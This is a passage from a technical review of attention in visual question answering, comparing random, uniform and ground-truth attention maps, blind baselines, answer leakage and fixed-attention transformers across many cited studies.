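| compare (two or more objects) | 57.79% | 56.32% | −1.47 |

On compare questions, UpDown did no better than a model without the image, so random attention could hardly lower its accuracy on those questions unless it made UpDown less accurate than that model. Over all questions, UpDown beat the model without the image by 8.67 points, not much more than the 7.39 points it lost with random attention in Chen and colleagues' test. But these figures come from separately trained copies of UpDown and possibly from different questions, so they can't show whether random attention removed nearly all the benefit of the image.

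The blind baseline isn't a lower bound either. A blind model has learned to answer from the question alone, while UpDown has learned to rely on image features, which a bad attention map can make misleading. If the question is whether the apple is red and all the attention is on a green bowl, UpDown may answer "no" where a blind model would have correctly guessed "yes". The true lower bound $L$ could therefore be well below 41%.

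Some questions depend on the image but hardly depend on where the model attends. On questions about the whole scene, such as the weather or the type of place, Hudson and Manning's blind baseline scored 27.22% and UpDown scored 60.29%. A simpler model given the image without object regions scored 56.57%. Anderson and colleagues show an example in which UpDown attends to a stovetop and correctly answers that the people are in a kitchen. A random map might land on a cupboard or a sink instead, but the answer would probably be the same because the evidence is spread over many regions.

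Transformers can also stay accurate because information can bypass a disrupted layer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. In one experiment, they disabled four, six or all eight attention heads in a single layer. Accuracy averaged across layers stayed close to its usual level. The average could hide a large drop for one layer, but for most layers the rest of the network was evidently enough to maintain accuracy.

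### Language bias in current models

Language bias has been a known problem since the first visual question answering datasets. Hudson and Manning cite an accuracy of 50% on the original VQA dataset for blind models, which answer without the image. Teney and colleagues describe how its successor, VQA v2, pairs each question with two images that have different answers. Blind models still got 67% of its yes-or-no questions and 27% of its open questions right. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces later attempts to reduce the bias, including test sets whose common answers differ from those in the training data, and notes that many questions in popular multimodal benchmarks can still be answered without the image.

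The bias can be very large in recent models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones. These shares include answers the models would have got right by chance, so they overstate how much the wording reveals about the answers.

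A second experiment by Asadi and colleagues avoids most of that uncertainty. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays. On questions held out from training, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so the questions must contain strong clues to their answers.

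Asadi and colleagues also found that prompt wording affects blind accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. So a blind score, like a random-attention score, is a result under one particular condition.

Blind baselines also differ in how they remove the image. *SAW-Bench* (2026) gives only the text to a separate language model, which shows how well the questions can be answered from text alone. Another option is to give the multimodal model itself a plain gray image, which shows how that model performs without useful visual information. The gray image is closer to a random-attention test, because both withhold visual information from a model trained with images.

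Training a model without images can have a very different effect from testing it without images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a model trained on questions without images improved by 0.137 when tested with real images, which was 57% of the improvement from training with images. When a gray canvas replaced the test images, the improvement shrank to 0.015. So training without images taught the model something it could use only when it had images.

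*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by replacing images with gray ones. The models scored 55–59% with the real image and 37–47% without it, but the difference varied by question type and was only 5–10 points on spatial questions. On a larger set of 500 part–whole questions, six models scored 67–95% with the image and 66–95% without it. Randomizing a model's attention on those part–whole questions would show almost nothing about whether its attention works.

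Other benchmarks leave much less room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a blind test on 522 visual tasks with three attempts at each. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the successes were guesses between two options, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. A model whose attention failed completely could score close to zero on such a benchmark, whereas the same failure might not show up at all on the part–whole questions.

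## Is accuracy with ground-truth attention a true upper bound?

UpDown's accuracy with ground-truth maps isn't a true upper bound, although Chen and colleagues treat it as the best the model could achieve. A different map might raise accuracy further, for example by giving some weight to regions that the annotations leave out.

With $c_n(\alpha)$ defined as it was for the lower bound, the true upper bound for the trained model is

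$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\alpha}\, c_n(\alpha)$$

which is the share of questions that the model gets right with at least one map. If $\alpha^*_n$ is the ground-truth map for question $n$, accuracy with ground-truth attention is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n(\alpha^*_n)$$

The maximum over all maps can't be smaller than the value for one of them, so $G$ is at most $U$.

$U$ would be a poor target, though, because some attention map will often produce the right answer by accident. A model that fails to recognize a red apple may still answer "red" if all the weight goes to a tomato. If each of 36 regions independently had a 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck when given all the weight, at least one would do so on 84% of questions. $U$ could therefore be close to 100% even for a model that recognizes very little.

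An experimenter can also supply ground-truth maps throughout training, so that the model's other weights adapt to them. The resulting accuracy, $T$, can be higher or lower than $G$ or $U$ because the model has different weights. Chen and colleagues measured $G$, but other researchers have called $T$ an "upper bound".

### Why another map might do better

Annotations can leave out context that the model uses. In *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020) asked a model whether there was a pink truck in the middle of a photograph, and the model reversed its answer when they covered an object in the background. They then tested several models on GQA after removing all background objects, meaning detected objects that do not overlap anything the question's program refers to. Even the more accurate models were not robust to such changes.

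A ground-truth map like the one Chen and colleagues built gives those background regions a weight of zero. In UpDown, removing a region is equivalent to setting its weight to zero and scaling up the others to sum to one. So ground-truth attention includes the removal that Yang and colleagues tested. They counted answers that changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because removing the background can take away a distraction or a useful clue.

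A single map also has to cover every step of a multi-step question. In the question about the bag to the left of the girl in jeans, averaging the maps over the steps gives the bag a weight of 0.11. If the margin is $4\alpha_1 - 1$, as in the earlier example, and the bag is the first region, the margin is −0.56 and the model answers wrongly. Uniform attention, which gives the bag a third of the weight, would produce the right answer, so ground-truth attention can do worse than no selection.

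UpDown's maps probably look quite different from this average. Chen and colleagues found that models' attention matched the regions of interest best at the third or fourth reasoning step, and that models tended to attend immediately to the objects needed at the end. An averaged map gives more weight to objects from the early steps, because these remain in the regions of interest for longer. Even so, merging the steps may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of AiR-M on one merged map per question, it scored 52.84% on test-dev, against 53.46% for the version with a separate map for each step.

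Finally, the averaged vectors the classifier received in training always contained a trace of every region. A ground-truth map removes that trace, so the resulting vector may be unlike anything the classifier learned to handle. UpDown's accuracy still rose, so the benefits of the ground-truth maps outweighed any harm from these problems.

### When the map gives away the answer

Some of those benefits may arise because a ground-truth map can reveal the answer, not because it directs attention to the right regions. Take the question "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" If there is one, the regions of interest are the bottle and the table. If there isn't, the rule for absent objects substitutes up to 20 objects that often appear with bottles. A person who saw only the weights could therefore answer without looking at the photograph, by checking whether the map is narrow ("yes") or broad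 ("no").

UpDown's classifier doesn't receive the attention weights, but the averaged vector it receives contains some information about them. If regions vary independently, an average of $n$ regions is typically $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the image's overall average as a single region is. The factor is 0.71 for two regions and 0.22 for 20, a difference a network could easily learn to detect.

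When the maps are replaced only after training, the classifier can't have learned this code from ground-truth maps. It might still respond to the code if UpDown's learned maps also tend to spread out when an object is missing, since it could then have learned to associate a blurred vector with "no". Chen and colleagues don't report results for these questions separately, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could matter. Suppose a tenth of the questions asked whether an object was present, and UpDown normally got 70% of them right. If the maps revealed every answer, overall accuracy would rise by 3 points, more than a third of an 8-point gain.

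Leakage is a much bigger problem if the model receives ground-truth maps during training. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the answer, and the breadth of the map would predict it perfectly on such questions. $T$ could then approach 100% on them even if the model couldn't recognize a bottle. AiR-M is less exposed because it has to produce its own maps at test time, and it has no basis for producing a broad one until it has detected that the object is missing.

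An experimenter can check for leakage by training a small classifier on the question and the sorted attention weights, with no image features. If the classifier beats the blind baseline on yes-or-no questions, the maps contain information about the answers.

Ground-truth maps can also replace part of the model's reasoning without revealing the answer. For "What color is the table the vase is below?", the map highlights the right table, so the model no longer has to work out which table is above the vase. The test then measures how well the model recognizes a color, and accuracy could improve even if the model didn't understand "below".

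### Graph tasks in which the right attention is known

It is hard to say what the right attention map for a photograph would be. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by using artificial tasks on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In one task, the network had to count the green nodes in a graph of colored nodes. In another, it had to count triangles, which are groups of three nodes all linked to each other. They also used images of handwritten digits, each divided into at most 75 patches that served as nodes.

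For the color task, the ground-truth map divides the weight equally among the green nodes. For triangles, the weight of node $i$ is

$$\alpha^*_i = \frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of triangles that contain the node. For digits, the patches that are not blank share the weight equally. The network multiplies each node's features by its weight and drops nodes whose weight is below a threshold.

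Knyazev and colleagues compared five conditions. A network without attention pooled all nodes. A network with learned attention received no guidance about the weights. A supervised network used ground-truth maps as training labels but had to predict its own maps at test time. The "upper bound" network used the ground-truth maps themselves. A weakly supervised network also predicted its own maps, but its training labels were estimated by removing one node at a time and measuring how much the prediction of a network without attention changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every condition except the weakly supervised one. GIN is a network that adds up the features of neighboring nodes, and ChebyGIN and ChebyNet also draw on nodes several links away.

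| Task and network | No attention | Learned | Supervised | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green nodes, larger graphs (GIN) | 71 | 13 | 96 | 100 |
| Green nodes, larger graphs with new colors (GIN) | 26 | 11 | 89 | 100 |
| Triangles (GIN) | 50 | 47 | 49 | 94 |
| Triangles, larger graphs (GIN) | 22 | 20 | 22 | 85 |
| Triangles (ChebyGIN) | 66 | 67 | 88 | 99.8 |
| Triangles, larger graphs (ChebyGIN) | 30 | 26 | 48 | 99.4 |
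| Digits (ChebyNet) | 97.4 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Digits with noise (ChebyNet) | 80 | 80 | 92.3 | 94.8 |

"Larger graphs" have up to 200 nodes in the color task and up to 100 in the triangle task, while the training graphs had at most 25. Some results varied widely between training runs. For example, GIN without attention averaged 71% on green nodes in larger graphs, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

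Knyazev and colleagues obtained the upper-bound results by training with ground-truth attention, so the last column gives $T$, whereas Chen and colleagues measured $G$. $T$ doesn't predict how a network trained with its own attention would respond to ground-truth maps at test time.

Even with ground-truth attention, GIN got 6% of the triangle questions wrong, and 15% on larger graphs. These errors can't come from attending to the wrong nodes, so they must come from the rest of the network. ChebyGIN made almost no errors with the same attention. The accuracy ceiling with ground-truth attention therefore depends on the network, and is a poor measure of how hard the task is.

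The triangle results may also owe something to leakage. Each triangle has three nodes, so the sum in the formula is three times the number of triangles. A node that belongs to exactly one triangle has a weight of 1/9 if the graph contains three triangles, and 1/15 if it contains five. A network could learn to read the count off the weights. GIN evidently did not do this reliably, but leakage may account for part of the rise from 50% to 94%. (In the color task, each green node's weight is one divided by the number of green nodes. This is less troubling, because a softmax that gave all green nodes the same high score would arrive at nearly the same weights without help.)

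On clean digits, the network with ground-truth attention scored 96.9%, slightly below the 97.4% of the network with no attention, so $T$ isn't an upper bound. This may be because blank patches help show a digit's shape, and the ground-truth map discards them. With noise added, the background becomes misleading, and discarding it helps a lot.

The supervised results suggest that much of the gap between accuracy with learned attention and accuracy with ground-truth attention may be impossible to close. Knyazev and colleagues scored each attention map by how reliably it ranked relevant nodes above irrelevant ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the triangles task, supervised GIN's maps scored only 76, and its accuracy was no better than without attention. ChebyGIN's maps scored 96, but it answered only 48% of the questions about larger graphs correctly, compared with 99.4% when it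 was given ground-truth maps.

In the color task, Knyazev and colleagues found that accuracy rose exponentially with the quality of the maps, and fell significantly even when the maps scored 99. They could only partly confirm this for triangles. If UpDown behaves similarly, somewhat better maps would close much less than a proportional share of the oracle gap. But the counting tasks are an extreme case, since missing one node makes the answer wrong.

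### Looking and recognizing

A model that attends to the right object still has to recognize it. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy improves when recognition is perfect. They trained a small transformer on GQA and replaced the usual image features with annotations. The model received each object's box and a symbol for its class. The fuller of their two descriptions also included the object's attributes. The input covered every annotated object, so the model still had to find the ones relevant to the question.

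This model answered 91.5% of GQA's validation questions correctly, while the same kind of model scored 61.7% with ordinary features from an object detector. The difference of nearly 30 points is far larger than the 8.00% that UpDown gained from ground-truth attention. However, this test was also more favorable, because the model trained on the perfect input. GQA's questions also come from the same annotations as that input, so the input contained almost everything needed to compute the answer.

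Kervadec and colleagues also took a model trained on annotated objects and, without changing its weights, gave it the object classes that a detector had predicted. It scored 58.8%. The unreliable labels removed most of the advantage of perfect visual input, even though the model still combined objects and words in the same way.

Recognition and attention depend on each other, so the error can't be divided into 30 points for recognition and 8 for attention. Kervadec and colleagues took the model that received perfect objects and replaced the attention maps with uniform ones in the heads that pass information from objects to words. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 52.8%. Perfect recognition was of little use once the model could no longer select among the objects. The same replacement in the heads that pass information between objects lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

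Conversely, perfect selection helps little if the model can't recognize what it selects, as the error about the policeman showed. A small oracle gap could therefore mean that the learned maps are already good, or that the classifier can't use better ones.

### Right attention and wrong answers in models of 2025

Newer models, which can describe photographs, also attend to the right place and answer wrongly. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied this with TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs, such as the words on a street sign. They compared a model's attention inside an annotated box around the text containing the answer with its average attention over other boxes of the same size. To filter out places that attract attention whatever the question, they first divided each attention weight by its value when the model was asked only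 to describe the image in general.

Zhang and colleagues examined four open models and found that attention inside the box was well above average in most layers, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. They conclude that the models attend to the right place but fail because they can't make out small details.

But above-average attention can still be a small share of the total. If a box covers 0.5% of an image and receives twice the average attention, about 99% of the attention still goes elsewhere. The models may attend to the text enough to produce a visible peak on an attention map, but too little to read it. Replacing the models' attention weights with ground-truth attention could separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

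Instead, they changed the image by cutting out the smallest square that contained the annotated box, enlarging it to the model's full input size, and supplying it with the original photograph. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with this crop. "Small" text occupies less than 0.5% of the image and "large" text at least 5%.

| Model | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
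|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 → 56 | 20 → 52 | 36 → 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 → 70 | 31 → 62 | 45 → 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 → 70 | 48 → 65 | 51 → 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 → 70 | 65 → 75 | 69 → 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 → 76 | 73 → 81 | 69 → 72 |

Every model improved, mostly on small and medium text, but none came close to 100%. Even with an enlarged picture of the right spot, GPT-4o got about a quarter of the questions about small text wrong. (All five models have since been superseded, and newer ones may read small text better.)

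A crop adds detail as well as pointing to a location, so these gains are not oracle gaps. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, in a 24 by 24 grid. Text that covers less than 0.5% of the image fills the area of fewer than three patches. Perfect attention could put all the weight on the patches containing the text, but it couldn't add pixels to them. After cropping, the same text may extend over hundreds of patches. The table fits this explanation, since the gains are smallest for large text, which was already legible.

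Zhang and colleagues also cropped images using the models' own attention maps. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.80% to 55.17%. On GQA, where most of the relevant objects are large, accuracy rose only from 60.48% to 60.97%. A single crop also can't cover several objects that are far apart, and they report that questions about relations and counting benefited least. The large gains from cropping on TextVQA therefore don't imply that current models would gain much from ground-truth attention on GQA.

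A method that adds no detail comes closer to a test of attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the deeper layers of several models gave more attention to annotated evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. To highlight the evidence, they chose the 10% of each model's layers whose attention best matched annotated boxes on 100 examples. They averaged and smoothed the attention from those layers, darkened the parts of the image that received little of it, and asked the question again.

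Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 points, with gains ranging from 3.6 to 11.1. Because the darkened image contains no new information, Liu and colleagues argue that the models had already perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

Several details weaken that conclusion. The highlighted areas came from a model's attention, so the gains don't measure what perfect annotations would achieve. For four of the eight models, the areas came from a different model's attention, because extracting the attention maps used too much memory. One of those four, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but this can't show that LLaVA-NeXT itself had attended to the evidence.

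When Liu and colleagues highlighted the images, they also changed the prompt to tell the models to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. All four sets of questions are about reading text, so this instruction could improve exact matches even without highlighting. They also tested a prompt that told the models to focus on the relevant visual evidence, and it changed accuracy by less than a point either way. But that prompt didn't restrict the answer to words in the picture, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from that restriction.

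## Does a model trained without learned attention do as badly as one that loses it after training?

A model trained from the start with uniform or random attention usually does better, often much better, than one that loses its learned attention after training, because its other weights adapt. But on some tasks, such as looking up a value in a list, models with a fixed attention map fail even when they have trained with it.

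Replacement after training measures how much one trained model depends on its attention. Replacement during training measures how much a model of that design needs learned attention to do the task. Let $A(\theta, \alpha)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ and attention $\alpha$. The two losses are

$$D_{\text{after}} = A(\theta_{\text{learned}}, \alpha_{\text{learned}}) - A(\theta_{\text{learned}}, \alpha_{\text{sub}})$$

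$$D_{\text{during}} = A(\theta_{\text{learned}}, \alpha_{\text{learned}}) - A(\theta_{\text{sub}}, \alpha_{\text{sub}})$$

where $\alpha_{\text{sub}}$ is the substitute attention and $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ are the weights of a model trained with it. Subtracting the second loss from the first leaves $A(\theta_{\text{sub}}, \alpha_{\text{sub}}) - A(\theta_{\text{learned}}, \alpha_{\text{sub}})$, which is the accuracy that the other weights recover by adapting.

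### How the other weights adapt

Suppose a model detects whether a photograph with three regions contains a bag. Each region contributes 1 if it holds the bag and 0 if it doesn't, so the attention-weighted sum equals the weight on the bag's region. If learned attention gives that region 0.7, the sum is 0.7 with a bag and 0 without one. Training might set the classifier's threshold halfway between, at 0.35. Switching to uniform attention after training lowers the sum for a bag to 0.33, just below the threshold, so the model answers "no" every time. If half the photographs contain a bag, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and $D_{\text{after}}$ is 50 points. A model trained with uniform attention would instead have a threshold of about 0.17 and get every question right, so $D_{\text{during}}$ is zero.

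Adaptation can't help if the substitute map destroys the information that the answer depends on. Imagine one photograph of a red bag and a blue box, and another of a blue bag and a red box. If each region's vector has separate entries for red, blue, bag and box, uniform attention gives ½ for all four entries in both photographs. No classifier could then work out the color of the bag. (It could if the vectors also had an entry for "red bag", which is one reason why the answer depends on the model's design as well as the task.)

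Chen and colleagues replaced UpDown's attention maps only after training, so their 7.39% drop is a $D_{\text{after}}$. A copy of UpDown trained with random maps would probably lose less. For example, Anderson and colleagues trained a version of their model on a plain image average, and it scored only 3.1 points below the version with attention over a grid.

### Text models with a single attention layer

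In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) gave text-reading recurrent networks uniform or random attention weights, either only at test time or throughout training. They also shuffled the learned weights, but only at test time. The table gives the accuracy with learned attention and the change in points under each replacement. Scores for Multi30k, a translation dataset, are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

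| Task | Learned | Uniform after training | Uniform during training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 83.4 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 90.7 | −6.3 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (review ratings) | 66.7 | −6.3 | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 96.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | −42.9 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 61.1 | −28.7 | −26.6 | −27.6 |
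| CNN (questions on news) | 63.4 | −55.9 | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| bAbI (questions on short stories) | 96.1 | −63.4 | −44.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −29.4 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

Random weights score within 1.5 points of uniform ones in every row. This is expected, because Vashishth and colleagues drew numbers between 0 and 1 and divided them by their total, which gives nearly uniform weights.

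The first four tasks have a single text as input. Across those datasets and two model designs, imposing uniform attention after training lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, while training with it lowered them by only about 0.5. On IMDB, the model trained with uniform weights shows that classifying film reviews hardly requires learned attention, so the 6.3-point drop from imposing those weights after training overstates its importance.

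Models adapted most in translation. On Multi30k, a dataset of image descriptions, a model whose learned attention was replaced with uniform attention after training scored 1.9 BLEU, so it could barely translate. A model trained with uniform attention reached 20.9, even though it received the same average of the source sentence for every word it wrote. On news commentary, the model trained with uniform attention scored 8.7 points lower than the one with learned attention, which itself scored only 12.6.

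On SNLI, training with uniform attention recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The model has to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. With uniform attention its accuracy was 33.9%, about the same as guessing. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the premise's words, and the hypothesis affects only the weights. Uniform weights therefore leave the classifier with no information about the hypothesis. The 41.8-point loss results from this design, so it doesn't show whether inference between sentences needs learned attention in general. UpDown is less affected by this problem because its classifier receives the question directly.

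Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained models with uniform attention as a baseline in *Attention is not not Explanation*, part of a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. They argued that a dataset is a poor test of that question if a model does just as well on it without learned attention. Their models were also recurrent networks, and all six tasks had two classes. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.

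| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Learned attention | Uniform during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SST | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 |

The loss was largest on the two sets of hospital records, where a document runs to about 2,000 tokens and a plain average gives each token a weight of about 0.0005. A single mention of a diagnosis could easily have almost no effect on the result. This dilution is a plausible reason for the larger loss, but six datasets are too few to separate the effect of document length from that of subject matter.

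In a second experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, and trained the model with uniform attention weights. F1 on the diabetes records fell from 0.706 to 0.404. The recurrent network had evidently made up for some of the missing learned attention, since it carries information from one word to the next and can spread evidence of a diagnosis over many positions before they are averaged. UpDown is less able to adapt in this way because its detector computes the region vectors without using the question.

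The word-by-word model reached an F1 of 0.753 on diabetes when trained with attention maps taken from the recurrent model, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights. The recurrent model's learned maps were therefore useful to a different model.

### Fixed attention maps in transformers

In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) trained transformers whose self-attention maps are the same for every text, so each head always mixes positions in the same proportions. One version started each head with a random map and adjusted it during training, while another kept the random map fixed. The paper calls both versions "random", although only the second uses random attention throughout. Translation is scored in BLEU. Language modeling is scored in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

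| Self-attention maps | English–German | English–French | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from each input | 27.67 | 41.57 | 38.21 |
| Constant, adjusted in training | 27.27 | 41.12 | 40.60 |
| Constant and random | 23.89 | 38.31 | 50.52 |

On English–German translation, using the same attention map for every input lowered BLEU by only 0.4 when the model could learn the map, and by 3.8 when the map was left random. Most of the benefit of learned self-attention here came from a good general pattern. In language modeling, Tay and colleagues found that many of the maps had become windows over nearby words. The random version also had fewer parameters in language modeling (53 million against 70 million), which may account for some of its higher perplexity.

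These translation models kept one important kind of learned attention, cross-attention, through which the decoder draws on the source sentence. Tay and colleagues replaced self-attention, which mixes positions within a text, but in most cases they could not replace cross-attention with simpler variants. That fits the result from Vashishth and colleagues, who shuffled attention weights in an ordinary trained transformer and found that translation suffered most from shuffling in cross-attention and in the decoder's first layer.

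Constant maps did worse on tasks that compare two sentences. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the model with trained constant maps averaged 75.1, against 83.5 for an ordinary transformer. It scored only 1 point lower on sentiment (91.2 against 92.2) but nearly 18 points lower on RTE, a small inference dataset (59.2 against 76.9). Tay and colleagues point out that the encoder receives the two sentences as one sequence, so self-attention has to match words between them.

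But accuracy on inference fell much less than in the recurrent models. On MultiNLI, it fell from 85.0% to 78.1%, whereas Vashishth and colleagues' model fell to about 34% when trained with uniform attention. The transformer's constant attention maps still passed information from both sentences to later layers. Inference therefore depends much less on learned attention when the network has another way to combine the two sentences.

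Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested a case between replacing attention after training and replacing it during training. They took pretrained transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, and replaced each head's attention maps with their average over many texts. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. Across six models and six tasks, performance fell by an average of 8% relative to the same models with ordinary attention.

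The drop varied widely between tasks. For the smaller version of RoBERTa, the score for identifying parts of speech was 0.93 with either kind of map, while sentiment fell from 0.91 to 0.87 and MultiNLI from 0.78 to 0.69. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell by about a third, from 0.47 to 0.31. This seems to contradict Hassid and colleagues' statement that no drop exceeded 20%, unless they meant an average over tasks.

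An averaged map is also far from random. About 90% of the maps gave much of their weight to each word itself or its neighbors, and this pattern survives averaging. RoBERTa did worse when Hassid and colleagues instead used maps built without data. For example, its score for recognizing names was 0.92 with its original attention, 0.89 with averaged maps, and 0.55 when each word attended only to itself. So the 8% drop comes from losing attention that responds to the input, and losing everything the heads had learned would cause a larger drop. Hassid and colleagues correctly describe their result as a lower bound on the best model with constant maps, since a better choice of constants could only raise the score.

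Two further results suggest that input-dependent attention matters more than the average implies. The better of the six models lost more when their attention maps were made constant. All the models pretrained to fill in missing words also lost more on that task than on the others. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialization in the task, since a model pretrained differently lost less. On this explanation, weights trained closely around particular attention maps can't easily work without them.

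### Why retrieval fails with a fixed map

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers with two forms of randomness that are easy to confuse. In MixiT, the map itself is random and fixed, so it is the same for every input. In Frozen-QK, the matrices that compute the queries and keys are random and fixed, but the maps still change with the input. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ in a Frozen-QK head is proportional to

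$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ never change, while $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors at the two positions. Training can still alter these vectors through the rest of the network, and so it can steer the attention maps. Frozen-QK does not have random attention in the sense of a map drawn without regard to the input.

Each of MixiT's attention maps is the identity matrix, which preserves a position's own content, plus small random numbers adjusted so that the weights sum to one. Unlike softmax weights, some of these weights can be negative. Dong and colleagues chose this form because deep networks with random attention otherwise tend to make all positions look alike.

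The table compares both models with an ordinary transformer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives log perplexity.

| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a list | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
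| Yelp sentiment | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Language modeling on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads a list of 1 to 30 key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and has to produce the matching value. Every list length is equally likely, so picking a listed value at random would succeed about 13% of the time. MixiT does no better, at 11.24%. The position of the right value depends on the final key, but MixiT's attention map is fixed, so the weight it gives each position doesn't change with that key.

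Ordinary transformers typically solve such tasks with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK formed these heads too. In one example, a first-layer head attended from each token to the one before it, so that the value's position also stored its key. A second-layer head then used the stored key to find the value. Dong and colleagues also proved that one layer with random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function of a sequence in which each output depends only on earlier inputs, provided the inputs are bounded. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, but the retrieval results suggest that it often can.

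The tasks that MixiT handled well rarely require the model to select which tokens to attend to. In the addition task, the digits of a ten-digit number are always in the same positions. A review's sentiment can often be judged from its words taken together, as the earlier results on IMDB and Yelp suggest.

Language modeling falls in between. If the logarithms are natural, MixiT's perplexity was about 2.6 times that of the ordinary transformer, and Frozen-QK's was about 1.3 times. Much of a text is predictable from common patterns, but the model often has to retrieve a name or number mentioned earlier. A loss averaged over all words can therefore overstate how well fixed attention would handle a long chain of reasoning, where a step may depend on one earlier result.

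Dong and colleagues also tested how many arbitrary associations each model could memorize. The ordinary transformer stored 2.98 bits per trainable parameter, and MixiT stored 2.18. A model with normal attention but frozen feed-forward layers (the layers that process each position separately) stored 1.13. Learned attention helped with memorization, but training the feed-forward layers helped more.

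### Training on the wrong regions

If ground-truth maps improve a finished model, as the oracle gap suggests, then training a model to rely on the annotated regions might improve it too, and the improvement would come from using those regions. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two methods that seemed to confirm this, HINT and SCR.

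Both methods start from a trained UpDown model and train it further so that its answers become more sensitive to the regions that people consider important. The sensitivity of an answer $a$ to a region's vector $v_i$ is

$$S(a, v_i) = \left(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{Q})\right)^\top \mathbf{1}$$

which sums the effects on the answer's probability of small changes in each of the vector's numbers. HINT and SCR therefore guide the use of regions without setting the attention weights directly.

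Earlier work reported gains of 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose answers follow different patterns in training and testing, so a model that guesses from the question does badly. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with deliberately wrong cues. In one condition they inverted the human importance scores, which made irrelevant regions count as important. In two others they assigned random scores, either once or anew in each pass through the data. They ran the same comparison on VQA v2, where the answer patterns don't change between training and testing. The table gives test accuracy for VQA-CP v2 and validation accuracy for VQA v2.

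| Cues in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
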